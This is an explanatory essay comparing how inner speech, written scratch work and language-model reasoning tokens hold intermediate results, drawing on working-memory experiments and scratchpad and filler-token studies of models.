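# Inner speech, scratch paper and model reasoning text as ways of holding intermediate results

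## Words and marks that hold intermediate results

People often need a piece of information only briefly, while doing something else. Someone who hears a seven-digit telephone number and has to wait half a minute for a free phone can repeat the number silently or write it down. Psychologists have studied both habits for decades. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do something that looks similar. Before answering a hard question, they often write out intermediate steps, which tends to improve their answers. People call this text a scratchpad or a chain of thought, borrowing terms from the human cases. Whether that borrowing is a good idea depends on how words and marks hold information in each case.

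The caller has to keep seven digits in the right order. In computing, this is called *state*, the information a process must have at a given moment to continue correctly. State changes during a task. After the caller has dialled three digits, the state is the remaining four, plus the fact that three have been dialled. State doesn't include details that make no difference to the dialling, such as who read the number aloud or how often the caller has repeated it since.

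The telephone number came from someone else, but in other tasks people have to keep values they produce themselves. In *Distributed cognition, representation, and affordance*, Zhang and Patel (2006) use the example of multiplying 965 by 273 on paper to show how people divide the work between head and page. The usual method gives 965 × 3 = 2,895, 965 × 70 = 67,550 and 965 × 200 = 193,000, which add up to 263,445. Each of those three products is an *interim result*, a value that someone works out partway through a task and needs later. The 2,895 is useful only for reaching the final answer, but a person who loses it has to work it out again.

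A caller who repeats the number is relying on *working memory*, the limited human capacity to keep information available while using it. Seven digits is about as many as most adults can repeat back in order. The repeating is a form of *inner speech*, or silent talking to oneself. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, define it as the experience of language without audible articulation, and they stress that people use it for much more than holding on to items, such as directing their own behaviour. Psychologists call repeating items to remember them *rehearsal*. Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2024), in *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, describe the mechanism behind it (the "phonological loop") as a speech-based store of limited capacity that loses information quickly and that silent repetition can refresh. If a passer-by interrupts the caller with a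 question, some of the digits may be forgotten, although psychologists still disagree about why.

Digits on the envelope take over that job. They are an *external representation*: marks or objects outside the head that carry information for a task. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, also include the beads of an abacus and the layout of things, such as the way written digits line up in columns. The obvious advantage of external representations over memory, as Kirsh (2010) notes in *Thinking with external representations*, is that they do not decay the way mental structures do, and a person can look at them again. In the multiplication above, the envelope carries the shapes and positions of the digits and the arrangement of the partial products, but the meaning of the symbol 5, the multiplication table and the procedure itself have to come from memory.

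Writing the number down is also a case of *offloading*, which means using a physical action to reduce what the mind must do. The term is broad. A written phone number is a standard example, and *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* lists it alongside a note by the door. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, include counting on the fingers and tilting the head to read rotated text, neither of which leaves a mark. *Offloading items from memory* includes using a calculator to work out a restaurant tip, but the calculator mostly does the arithmetic and stores almost nothing. So when people do better with a pencil or a calculator, we can't conclude from the improvement alone that storage was the reason.

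### Storing, adding a step, changing the form

A word or mark *stores a value* when it keeps something available that a person would otherwise have to remember or work out again. The 2,895 in the first row of the multiplication does this. We can test whether a word or mark stores a value by interfering with it. If somebody secretly changes the row to 2,985, the total comes out as 263,535, which is 90 too high. If somebody erases the row, the person doing the multiplication has to recompute it.

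Words and marks can also help by *giving the process another step*. Someone who mutters "right, let's see" before answering a question gains a second or two to think. The phrase contains nothing the answer needs, and any other phrase of the same length would presumably work as well.

Written marks can also *change the form* of information so that the next operation becomes easier. Zhang and Norman point out that 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII. Both notations record the same two numbers equally durably, so the difference can't be one of storage. Arabic digits put tens and units in separate places, which breaks the multiplication into products that people know by heart, such as 3 × 7. Zhang and Norman were objecting to psychologists' habit of treating written digits as mere memory aids. Kirsh similarly complains that the saving of memory and computation is "only part of the story". In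 one of Kirsh's examples, people read a sentence stating that, in a right-angled triangle, the median from the right angle to the hypotenuse is half as long as the hypotenuse. They don't need to remember anything, because the sentence stays in front of them, but most still draw the triangle.

This section is about how much of the help that words and marks give comes from storage. Extra steps and easier forms might also explain the same improvements, and these explanations are hard to separate because a single act can involve all three. Someone who writes partial products in aligned columns stores the values, breaks the job into smaller pieces and sets up the addition. An experiment that only compares people with and without paper can't show how much each of these contributes.

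### One token at a time

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a short word, part of a longer one, a punctuation mark or a few digits. The way numbers are split into tokens can affect a model's arithmetic. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) put spaces between the digits of numbers so that each digit would be its own token.

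The model produces its text one token at a time. It takes in everything so far, including the user's question, and runs it once through its layers, which are successive stages of calculation whose number the designers fix in advance. That run is a *forward pass*, and it yields the next token. The token goes on the end of the text, and the lengthened text becomes the input to the next forward pass. Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes*, write this as

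$$x_{t+1} = M(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $M$ is the model and $x_1$ to $x_t$ are the tokens so far. A great deal happens inside $M$. As Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, point out, one forward pass involves billions of computations and then collapses into a single token. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that the growing string of tokens is the only thing that carries information from one pass to the next.

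A model that answers 29 + 57 directly, digit by digit, has to produce the 8 of 86 first. The 8 depends on the 1 carried from 9 + 7 = 16, so the forward pass that produces it must account for a carry that appears nowhere in the text. If the model generates some working first, it can add the units, write down a 6 and a carry of 1, and leave the tens to later passes, which will have the written 1 in their input. *Reasoning tokens* are the tokens a model generates before its answer or action, and here the written 1 is a reasoning token that holds an intermediate result.

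Lanchantin and colleagues trained models to insert notes while still working through a text, and they describe these notes as both reasoning steps and working memory. In their example of memory, a program sets x to 5 and later adds 1. The model notes that x = 6, which keeps the current value in the text for later use. In their example of a reasoning step, the text states that Alice has the box and that Alice is at the park. The model writes that the box is at the park, and can combine this with a later statement that the key is in the box. This second note is surely storage too, since the conclusion about the box has to stay available until the key is mentioned. Taking a step and keeping its result are therefore hard to separate when the model does both by writing tokens.

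### The scratchpad label and what it suggests

Nye and colleagues introduced the word "scratchpad" for this kind of text in 2021. Models at the time could write a simple program and then fail to predict its output. The researchers suggested that this was partly because a model had to give such an answer in one forward pass, so it could not use more computation on a harder problem. They kept the model's design the same but trained models to write out the steps of a method in a buffer, the scratchpad, before giving the answer. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad contained the school method of addition, column by column, with the carry written after the letter C.

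The scratchpad worked well on several tasks. The researchers trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one did better the larger they were. On evaluating polynomials, the scratchpad raised the accuracy of a model trained further on the task from 31.8% to 50.7%. But it did worse than direct output when the researchers had only 374 human-written programming tasks to train on. A model that traced each program line by line solved 5.1% of the test tasks, while a model that gave the output directly solved 10.3%.

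Nye and colleagues were right to list extra computing time and stored intermediate state as separate advantages, but their comparisons could not separate the effects of the two. A model with a scratchpad gets more forward passes than one without, has the carry in its input, and has learned to add one column at a time, which is an easier form of the problem. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) likewise says that generated tokens provide both additional computing steps and lasting state. Some later usage puts more emphasis on storage. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scratchpad as a persistent working memory in which a model stores and reuses earlier results, and contrasts it with chain of thought, where intermediate values appear in sequence but are not explicitly managed. The basic mechanism is the same in both, since the model generates tokens that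 become part of its input.

Baherwani and colleagues have evidence that storing values in the text cannot be the whole explanation. They made models answer without written working, but first inserted a fixed run of filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was identical for every question, so its visible content could not record anything about a particular problem. Many of the 13 models tested still did better with it. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. That looks like a benefit from extra computation, but the researchers are cautious about this interpretation because inserting tokens also changes the positions of the other tokens and how the model uses them. In one multiplication test with another model, the gain remained even when the filler had no access to the question, so extra work on that question can't explain the gain there.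 The gains were also small compared with those from written reasoning, so storage could still account for much of the benefit of writing.

The analogy used for a model's reasoning text affects what readers expect to find in it. If the text is like scratch paper, readers should expect a few figures that the solver needed to keep, with much of the thinking elsewhere. If it is like inner speech, they may expect something closer to the thinking itself. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) draws comparisons with human thinking, but calls at least one speculative and warns against treating models as human.

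Levy and colleagues think both of the usual labels for model reasoning text are misleading. "Chain of thought" suggests that the text contains the complete reasoning. "Scratchpad" obscures a difference between people and models. People use paper to supplement a memory that keeps working, whereas the model, on their account, carries only the tokens from one pass to the next. They instead compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person forgets everything that has happened since entering. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person might do several calculations mentally and write down only the result, or use private abbreviations, so an outsider reading the board could easily misunderstand it.

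These pictures also lead to different guesses about what happens when somebody tampers with the text. A person with scratch paper may remember that the first row was 2,895 and notice that it is now 2,985. The person at the whiteboard has no such memory and could catch the change only by reworking the figure from the original problem, so a false figure should cause more errors there. A model's later passes may also not use the written figure at all, as *Understanding LLM Failures* allows, in which case changing it would not affect the answer.

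## How silent repetition keeps a list of words in mind

People who hear a telephone number usually start repeating it straight away. The best-known explanation of how this works goes back to *Working Memory* (Baddeley and Hitch, 1974), which divided working memory into several parts. One part is the phonological loop. *Absolute and proportional measures of potential markers of rehearsal* (Jarrold, Danielsson and Wang, 2015) divides this loop into a store that holds words by their sound and a rehearsal process that makes up for fading in the store.

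When the caller hears "seven", the sound of the word goes directly into the store and leaves a trace. The trace starts to fade at once and becomes useless within a couple of seconds unless the caller silently repeats "seven", which puts the word back into the store and refreshes the trace. The caller does the same for the other digits, then starts again from the first.

A printed number has no sound, so the caller first has to say each digit silently to get it into the store. In this account, silent speech therefore both turns print into sound and renews traces that would otherwise fade.

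### Speaking rate and memory span

This account leads to a simple estimate of how many words a person can hold. Suppose that a trace lasts $T$ seconds and that the person repeats $r$ words a second. Going once round a list of $n$ words takes $n/r$ seconds. Each word has to come round again before its trace has gone, so $n/r$ can't be longer than $T$, and the longest list that the person can keep going is about

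$$n \approx r \times T$$

If a trace lasts two seconds, someone who says three words a second can hold about six words. A seventh word would stretch the cycle to 2.3 seconds, and some traces would fade before the person repeated those words. Someone who says two words a second can hold only about four.

The two-second figure comes from Baddeley, Thomson and Buchanan (1975), in *Word Length and the Structure of Short-Term Memory*. They showed 14 people lists of five words, one word every two seconds. The words in a list all had the same number of syllables, from one ("stoat", "zinc") to five ("hippopotamus", "aluminium"). The lists came in random order, so nobody could prepare for long or short words. The researchers also timed how quickly people could read the words aloud. When they plotted the average number of words recalled, $S$, against the reading rate in words per second, $R$, the five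 word lengths fell close to a straight line:

$$S = 0.17 + 1.87R$$

At a reading speed of two words a second, this gives 3.9 words recalled. The slope is 1.87 seconds, which the researchers took to mean that people remember roughly as much as they can read aloud in two seconds. People who read faster also tended to remember more, with a correlation of about 0.69.

The formula is a rough guide, though. No list had more than five words, so the figure of six for a fast speaker is beyond the range tested. The constant also depends on how one measures speaking rate. In a smaller experiment with eight people, Baddeley and colleagues got about 1.6 seconds from reading speed and about 1.3 seconds from how fast people could repeat three words over and over. If span were simply rate times lifetime, the line would pass through zero, but its intercept of 0.17, though small, was statistically different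 from zero.

### Long words and similar-sounding words

The formula predicts that people will remember fewer long words than short ones, because long words take longer to repeat. Psychologists call this the *word-length effect*. In one of the 1975 experiments, eight students heard lists of five country names. They recalled an average of 4.17 names in the right position when the names were short, such as Chad and Cuba, but only 2.80 when they were long, such as Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan.

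Long names have more syllables and take longer to say, so this result alone doesn't show which of the two affects recall. The researchers chose two-syllable words that had the same number of speech sounds but different speaking times. "Bishop" and "wicket" are quick to say, while "Friday" and "harpoon" are slower. Students recalled 72.2% of the quick words and 61.6% of the slow ones.

When the researchers repeated this with printed words, the effect did not appear at first. Two of the eight people did much better on the slow words. The researchers asked a further group how they remembered the lists, and those who did better on the slow words said they had pictured the words instead of repeating them. A new group, told to repeat the words, recalled 71.7% of the quick words and 53.4% of the slow ones. So people don't automatically rehearse every list they see, and an experiment on rehearsal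 can go wrong if its participants prefer another method.

Words that sound alike are harder to remember in order. In *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, Baddeley (2021) recalls an early experiment in which people tried to remember five words in order. They got about 80% right with words like "pit", "day" and "cow", but only about 10% with words like "mat", "can" and "man". Similar meanings made much less difference. People got about 65% right with words like "huge", "big" and "large", and 75% with unrelated adjectives. When people had to learn lists of ten words over several attempts, meaning mattered more than sound.

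A store that holds words by their sound would produce this *phonological similarity effect*. If a trace of "mat" has partly faded, what remains may fit "man" just as well. The effect also occurs with printed letters, which have no sound until somebody names them. Jarrold and colleagues explain that psychologists therefore treat it as a sign that people have silently named what they saw.

### Keeping the inner voice busy

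If silent speech does these two jobs, using it for something else should interfere with both. The usual method is *articulatory suppression*, in which a person repeats an irrelevant word such as "the" while reading or hearing a list.

Baddeley and colleagues had 12 students repeatedly count aloud from one to eight while reading lists of words. The students remembered fewer words, and short words were no longer easier to remember than long ones. The similarity effect also disappears when people read words under this kind of suppression. Both results make sense if the words never enter the sound-based store, where their sounds and speaking times would affect recall.

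Heard words enter the store without silent repetition, so the similarity effect should survive suppression, and it does. The word-length effect should still disappear, because it depends on how quickly people can repeat the words, and suppression prevents them from repeating. In the 1975 experiments, however, people still did better on short heard words while counting. Baddeley, Lewis and Vallar (1984), in *Exploring the Articulatory Loop*, later found that suppression did remove the effect for heard words. One possible reason is that the people in 1975 stopped counting as soon as the list ended, so they could rehearse during recall.

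*Two Systems of Maintenance in Verbal Working Memory* (Mora and Camos, 2013) mentions two earlier studies in which speaking aloud hardly changed the word-length effect. Mora and Camos controlled the timing and amount of speech more closely, and found the effect when people were silent but not when they spoke.

Suppression also doesn't completely stop silent naming. In *Phonological recoding under articulatory suppression*, Norris, Butterfield and colleagues (2017) showed 36 people printed lists and asked them to press a button whenever a word rhymed with an earlier one, then recall the list. Half of them had to keep saying "racket". Suppression reduced detection of neighbouring rhymes with different spellings, such as "tough" and "stuff", from 92% to 55%. It also raised false alarms to neighbouring pairs that only looked as if they rhymed, such as "leaf" and "deaf", from 30% to 64%. Even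 so, people under suppression detected real rhymes far more often than chance, so they still had some information about sound. Norris and colleagues suggest that suppression makes silent naming so difficult that people do it only when the task requires it. If so, people who show no similarity effect under suppression didn't rely on the sounds of the words but may still have been able to use them.

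The "inner voice" doesn't require the ability to move the mouth. Baddeley describes a patient with locked-in syndrome who could not articulate but had a fairly normal memory span, with the usual effects of word length and similar sounds. Rehearsal seems to depend on preparing speech in the brain.

### Doubts about speaking time

The link between speaking time and memory is now much less certain than it seemed in 1975. Among other differences, short words tend to have more "neighbours" than long ones. These are words that differ by one letter or sound, such as "bat" and "cot" for "cat". People remember words with many neighbours better, perhaps because related words in long-term memory help them reconstruct a damaged memory trace.

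Guitard, Neath and Surprenant (2025), in *Word length vs. lexical factors*, tried to separate length from these other differences. People saw five words, then saw the same five again, and had to say whether the order had changed. The researchers scored their sensitivity to a change, with zero meaning guessing. When the short and long words also differed in many other ways, people scored 1.86 on the short words and 1.34 on the long ones. The researchers then tested 140 other students on two- and three-syllable words matched on 19 properties, including neighbours. These students scored 1.48 on the shorter words and 1.40 on the longer ones when the words came from a large set, and 1.33 and 1.36 when they came from a small one. In a third experiment, the words were equally long, and people scored 1.74 on those with many neighbours and 1.44 on those with fewer.

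A difference of one syllable is a fairly weak test of length, but Guitard and colleagues also cite their earlier experiments on ordinary recall, in which people remembered carefully matched one- and three-syllable words equally well. They report another problem for the 1975 findings. When words have the same number of syllables but take different times to say, people remember the quicker ones better only if the words come from the original 1975 set. Three other sets produced no such advantage.

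Not everyone accepts that speaking time is irrelevant. *Is the superior verbal memory span of Mandarin speakers due to faster rehearsal?* reports that Mueller, Seymour and colleagues measured speaking rates and similarity more carefully and concluded that speaking time was crucial, but that other researchers disputed their measures. It is very hard to find two sets of words that differ only in speaking time.

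The straight line in the 1975 data still usefully describes how much those people remembered. But it can't show that a memory trace lasts two seconds if the long words were harder to remember for some other reason. Psychologists also disagree about whether repeating the words is what keeps them from being forgotten.

### Reasoning with a full memory

Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington studied a patient, K.F., who could repeat back only about two digits but had normal long-term learning and no general cognitive deficit. This conflicted with the view, held by many psychologists around 1970, that a single short-term store held information and also carried out much of thinking. On that view, someone with a badly damaged store should struggle with almost everything.

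Such patients are rare, and Baddeley and Hitch had none to test, so they gave healthy students a similar problem by filling their short-term memory with letters or digits while they did other tasks. One task was to read a sentence such as "A is not preceded by B" and say whether it was true of a pair of letters such as AB. Remembering one or two extra letters made no reliable difference to how quickly students did this.

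With six letters to remember, the results depended on the instructions. Students who had to recall the letters perfectly took 4.73 seconds per problem, up from 2.73 seconds with no letters to remember. Students who were told that both tasks mattered equally hardly slowed down, but they remembered only 3.7 of the six letters. The first group's delay was about the same for easy and hard sentences. They may have rehearsed the letters for a couple of seconds before starting the problem, in which case the two tasks would not have competed for the same memory.

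To prevent this, Baddeley and Hitch had 12 students speak aloud continuously while they solved the problems, at four or five words a second. The words that the students had to say made a large difference:

| What the student said | Average time per problem | Errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 2.79 s | 8.1% |
| "The", repeatedly | 3.13 s | 10.6% |
| "One" to "six", repeatedly | 3.22 s | 5.6% |
| Six random digits, repeatedly | 4.27 s | 10.3% |

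Saying random digits slowed the students by about a second and a half. Saying "the" or counting kept their speech just as busy but slowed them by less than half a second, a difference that was not statistically reliable. The random digits changed on every problem, so the students had to remember them as well as say them. The digits also slowed the students more on harder sentences, such as negative and passive ones.

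This comparison nearly separates the effect of storage from the effect of talking. But repeating a new string of digits probably needs more attention than counting to six, as well as more memory, so some of the extra delay could come from keeping the repetition accurate.

Other tasks showed a similar pattern. Baddeley and Hitch read short passages to 15 students who were also given digits. The students scored 5.9 out of 8 on questions about the passages when they only copied the digits down, 5.6 when they had to remember three at a time, and 4.8 when they had to remember six. Students learning lists of 16 words recalled 31.8% of the words with no digits to remember, 31.2% with three and 24.8% with six.

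### A central executive separate from the loop

Students who reasoned while holding up to eight digits in mind became only about 50% slower, and their error rate stayed at around 5%. If people reasoned with the same store that holds digits, six digits should have left them almost unable to reason. Baddeley says that he and Hitch expected something like this and were surprised by the result.

Baddeley and Hitch concluded that a separate part of working memory, the *central executive*, handles control and reasoning, and that it has its own limited capacity. In their account, the loop can hold about three items with little help. With six, the executive has to use some of its capacity on the digits, for instance to group them or to work out what a half-faded trace must have been, which leaves less for the problem. This explains why a small load has almost no effect and a large one slows people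 without stopping them. It also explains the case of K.F., whose loop was damaged but whose executive still worked.

In this model, silent repetition keeps words available but doesn't do any reasoning with them. A student can repeat "A is not preceded by B" without finding out whether it is true of AB. Repetition may still help by keeping the wording available while the executive works on it. There is some evidence that the students used the loop this way. They solved about 43 problems in three minutes when the two letters had different-sounding names, but about 40 when the names sounded alike.

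Later experiments support the split by interfering with attention and silent speech separately. The review *Attentional and non-attentional systems in the maintenance of verbal information* describes two studies in which people remembered words while judging locations, which takes attention, or while repeating "oui" in time with beeps, which blocks rehearsal. Some did both and some did neither. The review concludes that people can keep words in mind in two independent ways, one using attention and the other using silent speech.

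The loop seems to matter for learning new words. Baddeley and colleagues in Milan studied PV, a patient whose short-term memory for words was very poor after a stroke, although her other abilities were normal. PV learned pairs of familiar Italian words as quickly as other people. But when she tried to learn eight Russian words, she had learned none of them by the time everyone in the comparison group knew all eight. A familiar word is already stored in long-term memory, while a new one is at first just a string of sounds that the learner has to keep in mind.

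### What remains of the model

Hitch and colleagues keep the basic idea of the loop as a store that silent repetition can refresh. They also keep the distinctions between storing information and controlling what happens to it, and between memory for words and memory for what people see.

They no longer insist that traces fade just because time passes. After the disputes over word length and other evidence against decay, they expect the cause of forgetting to remain unsettled until there are better ways to study it. They argue that this doesn't undermine the general idea of the loop, which seems reasonable, since people could lose words through interference and still benefit from repeating them. But the uncertainty leaves the span formula without an agreed explanation.

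The original model also didn't explain how people keep words in the right order, which is essential for remembering a telephone number. Hitch and colleagues have since simulated this on a computer by having the items compete to be recalled next. The simulation reproduces the effects of word length, similar sounds and suppression, along with the kinds of ordering mistakes people make.

The loop is also too small to hold everything people can repeat back. They remember far more words when the words form a sentence, because they can draw on what they know about language. Hitch and colleagues therefore add another store, the *episodic buffer*, which combines sounds, images and knowledge from long-term memory.

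Hitch and colleagues think the central executive is the part most in need of work. Critics have complained that it is little more than a name for a small person inside the head who makes the decisions. Some psychologists would replace it with many separate processes and no central control. Hitch and colleagues think it is too early for that, but admit they can't yet explain how the executive does its many jobs. Their computer models of the loop have no executive. The models can repeat a list in order, but they need further assumptions to use it for reasoning or mental arithmetic.

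## Does repetition itself protect the memory?

People who rehearse more tend to remember more. Souza and Oberauer (2018), in *Does articulatory rehearsal help immediate serial recall?*, describe an experiment by Tan and Ward in which people saw lists of six words and said aloud whatever they were rehearsing. When the words came slowly, people often repeated the list from the first word each time a new one appeared, which psychologists call *cumulative rehearsal*. Those who managed longer runs usually recalled more words in the right order. Souza and Oberauer (2020), in *No Evidence That Articulatory Rehearsal Improves Complex Span Performance*, put the correlation at 0.46 across several such experiments.

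People can only rehearse words they still remember, so someone with a good memory will produce long runs of rehearsal and also do well on the test, even if the rehearsal doesn't help. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to change how much people rehearse and see whether their recall changes.

### What suppression leaves open

Many experiments stop people from rehearsing. Pougeon, Belletier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory*, found that students could remember 6.85 letters on average when they were free to stay silent, compared with 4.00 for a second group who had to keep saying "ba-bi-bou".

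The second group may have lost almost three letters because they couldn't repeat them, or because "ba-bi-bou" is also speech and its sounds got into memory and mixed with the letters. Psychologists call this mixing *interference*, as opposed to *decay* over time. If interference explains the loss, the experiment doesn't show that rehearsal helped.

The two explanations differ about the effect of time. If traces decay, people who can't rehearse should forget more the longer they wait. Souza and Oberauer cite several experiments in which longer suppression did not cause more forgetting unless people had to say varied material. In *Evidence Against Decay in Verbal Working Memory*, Oberauer and Lewandowsky gave people six letters to remember, with four difficult visual searches before and after each letter. Larger searches made people hold the letters for up to twice as long, but recall didn't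 get worse, whether or not people also had to talk. *In Search of Decay in Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Berman, Jonides and Lewis, 2009) found only a very small effect of decay and a much larger effect of interference.

Other results are harder to explain by interference. In *The effect of processing load on loss of information from short-term memory* (Norris, Hall and colleagues, 2018), 54 people listened to four consonants and then named the colours of words on a screen. One group saw words that matched their colours, such as "red" in red, every 750 milliseconds. A second group did the harder *Stroop task* at the same pace, with words that conflicted with their colours, such as "green" in red. A third group saw matching words every 500 milliseconds. After 12 seconds, the Stroop group's recall was only 61% of the first group's, and the third group did about as badly as the Stroop group.

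The Stroop group named 15 colours, the same number as the group that did better, so the amount of interfering speech can't explain the difference. The fast group named 23 colours and did no worse than the Stroop group. Decay can't explain the results by itself either, because all three groups waited equally long and none seemed to have time to rehearse. Norris and colleagues concluded that the demands of the other task strongly affect how quickly people forget. They also cite an older finding that people forget quickly while counting backwards in threes but hardly at all while repeating "the". Suppression tasks therefore differ in how much attention they take as well as in the sounds they add, so a drop in recall can't show how much of the damage came from blocking rehearsal.

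### Rehearsal in a computer model

In *Rehearsal in serial recall*, Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2015) asked whether rehearsal would work even if memories did fade. They built a computer model with decaying memory traces and rehearsal, then ran it on standard memory tasks. Rehearsal often failed to make up for the decay.

Rehearsal can strengthen errors, because the model has to retrieve a word before it can rehearse it. Suppose the list is "lamp, river, coat, bell" and the traces have faded a little. When the model gets to the third word, it may retrieve "bell" by mistake and put it back into memory as the third word. Even if the model retrieved each word correctly 95% of the time, it would get through a six-word list without a mistake only about 74% of the time, and through three rounds in a row about 40% of the time.

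Cumulative rehearsal also favours the early words, because they are available for longer. Someone who repeats the list so far after each new word says the first of six words six times and the last word once. In the model, words compete to be recalled, and the first few can become so strong that one of them is recalled in place of a later word. Recall then improves at the start of the list but worsens at the end, so the overall benefit is small or zero.

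Lewandowsky and Oberauer also tried rehearsal in a model where all forgetting comes from interference. Rehearsal made essentially no difference, since the traces didn't weaken with time.

The decay model did considerably better with *refreshing*, keeping an item available by briefly attending to it without saying it. It did worse with both refreshing and rehearsal than with refreshing alone. The researchers thought there was little evidence that people refresh items in these tasks, but other psychologists disagree. Camos, Lagner and Barrouillet (2009), in *Two maintenance mechanisms of verbal information in working memory*, treat refreshing and rehearsal as separate ways of keeping words available. That separation would explain why Mora and Camos found that a task requiring attention lowered recall but, unlike speaking, left the word-length effect in place.

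Refreshing may also depend on what people already know. *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* discusses an experiment in which people forgot unfamiliar visual characters during an empty delay, but not English letters. One suggestion is that the unfamiliar characters have no single entry in long-term memory, so people can't refresh them.

Norris and colleagues argue that the failure of rehearsal in the 2015 simulations is specific to that model. In an earlier model by Page and Norris, people rehearse only while they can still repeat the whole list so far, perhaps up to the fourth item. The memory traces have hardly faded by then, so the model makes no mistakes. People can remember a short list indefinitely by rehearsing it, but may forget even three letters within about 20 seconds if they can't rehearse. Norris and colleagues accept that errors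 build up in longer lists. Even when people heard the same correct eight-item list each time, their mistakes tended to resemble their earlier ones.

Both sides therefore expect trouble when people rehearse more items than they can reliably remember. They disagree about whether rehearsing fewer items helps.

### Getting people to rehearse more

Souza and Oberauer tested this by changing how people rehearsed. They didn't tell anyone to stop rehearsing, partly because people might do it silently anyway. They also reasoned that if having a list in mind tends to set off rehearsal, telling people not to rehearse might amount to telling them to forget.

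In the first two experiments, 48 students saw lists of six German words, with five seconds per word in the main conditions. In one condition they could rehearse aloud however they liked, and in another they had to rehearse cumulatively as well as they could. Half the students recalled the words by speaking and half by typing.

The instruction clearly changed what people did. People who recalled by speaking went from 21.9 rehearsed words per list to 31.3, and their longest correct run from the start of the list grew from 3.5 words to 4.4. People who typed went from 19.2 rehearsed words to 30.0, and their longest run grew from 2.7 to 3.9. But neither group recalled more words in the right position. For the speaking group, the results were about seven times as likely if the instruction did not help as if it did, and for the typing group about ten times as likely. The typing group remembered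 the early words better but lost about as much at the end of the list, similar to the pattern in the simulation.

The next experiment added *fixed rehearsal*, in which people repeat only the latest word until another appears. The 24 students rehearsed 17.6 words per list when left to themselves, 36.2 under the cumulative instruction and 28.4 under the fixed one. Both instructions made recall worse. Fixed rehearsal doubled the number of times people said the last three words but did not improve their memory for them.

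Some colleagues suggested that people had already been rehearsing in the way that suited them best, so any instruction could only interfere. Souza and Oberauer therefore gave 24 new students the lists that people in the typing experiment had seen. For some lists, each student read aloud between words what one of those earlier people had chosen to rehearse. For other lists, the student read "babibu" aloud. Since the words to rehearse were on the screen, a student who had forgotten one could still say it.

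Students put no more words in the correct position after reading the rehearsals than after reading "babibu". The results were about 11 times as likely if rehearsal did not help with this as if it did. However, rehearsal did help them remember which words had been in the list. Ignoring order, they recalled 77% of concrete words and 58% of abstract words after reading the rehearsals, compared with 66% and 45% after "babibu". They must therefore have put more words in the wrong position.

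This benefit to memory would still help someone trying to remember six things to buy, though it would be less useful to someone dialling a telephone number. The procedure may also have made order harder to learn, because the students read out earlier people's mistakes as well as their correct rehearsals.

People remembered slow lists better than fast ones, but time to rehearse may not fully explain why, since concrete words benefited more than abstract ones. In the last experiment, slow presentation helped people remember concrete words even though they were saying "babibu" between words. Souza and Oberauer think people may have used the extra time to picture the words or connect them with each other, but admit that concrete words might benefit for some other reason.

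In a 2020 study, Souza and Oberauer gave people more practice at rehearsing. Between the words of a list, students judged whether a line would fit into the gap between two squares, a task that takes attention but no speech. One group of 28 then practised cumulative rehearsal without the judgements before trying the full task again. A control group of 27 did the same tasks with no instruction to rehearse.

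| | Trained group, before | Trained group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Words rehearsed per list | 21.8 | 36.9 | 20.4 | 18.3 |
| Longest correct run | 3.08 | 4.35 | 2.53 | 2.47 |

The trained group's recall did not improve. The control group's did, although they were rehearsing no more than before.

Souza and Oberauer again consider the objection that people already rehearse as much as is good for them. They reply that, if so, people who rehearse less would lose nothing by it, and the correlation between rehearsal and recall would need another explanation. This reply removes the correlation as evidence for rehearsal, but people might still benefit from the rehearsal they do anyway. Of these experiments, only the comparison with "babibu" tests that possibility directly.

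Another objection is that six words are too many to rehearse accurately. Souza and Oberauer point out that their instructions produced longer runs without mistakes. They add that people who can rehearse a short list perfectly could also recall it perfectly, so they don't need to rehearse it. This second argument works only if the test is immediate. Someone waiting for a phone may need to keep repeating a number that was easy to recall at first.

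### Evidence that repetition helps

Lucidi, Langerock and colleagues (2015), in *Working memory still needs verbal rehearsal*, tried to reduce people's chances to rehearse without adding interference. They showed 24 students lists of consonants. In the four seconds after each consonant, "ba" appeared on the screen one, three or six times, and the students had to say it each time. They could remember 5.75 consonants with one "ba", 5.23 with three and 5.06 with six.

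All three conditions had the same waiting time and the same distracting syllable, "ba". In the interference model that Lucidi and colleagues wanted to test, a repeated distractor adds almost nothing to memory after its first appearance, so five more repetitions should do little harm. But if people need their voices to rehearse, each extra "ba" leaves less time for rehearsal. Extra repetitions didn't affect memory for locations, which people would not normally rehearse in words.

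The interference model could still explain the 12% drop if each "ba" takes attention, which in that model people need to clear distractors from memory. Lucidi and colleagues found that the model could reproduce the drop if each "ba" occupied attention for 250 milliseconds. They think this is far too long for repeating a syllable, since people need about that long to take in a new item. In an earlier experiment, pressing a key for each of 11 squares had done no more harm to memory than pressing it for five.

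Barrouillet, Gorin and Camos (2020), in *Simple Spans Underestimate Verbal Working Memory Capacity*, started from the puzzle that people usually remember only about six letters, though they should be able to remember eight if they have two systems that each hold four. People can remember about four letters when they can't rehearse, presumably by using attention. They also seem able to keep about four letters in the loop without using attention. When people judged whether digits were odd or even while remembering letters, up to four letters had no effect on their speed as long as they were free to rehearse.

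The researchers suspected that people waste some of this capacity by trying to rehearse the whole list. They developed the *maxispan* procedure, in which people repeat only the first few letters aloud until the list ends. For the list F, K, M, R, T, B, L, S, a person might keep saying "F, K, M, R" while the other four letters appear. Because the person is already speaking, the later letters can't enter the loop, and the person has to hold them by attention. At recall, the person says the repeated letters first and then the others.

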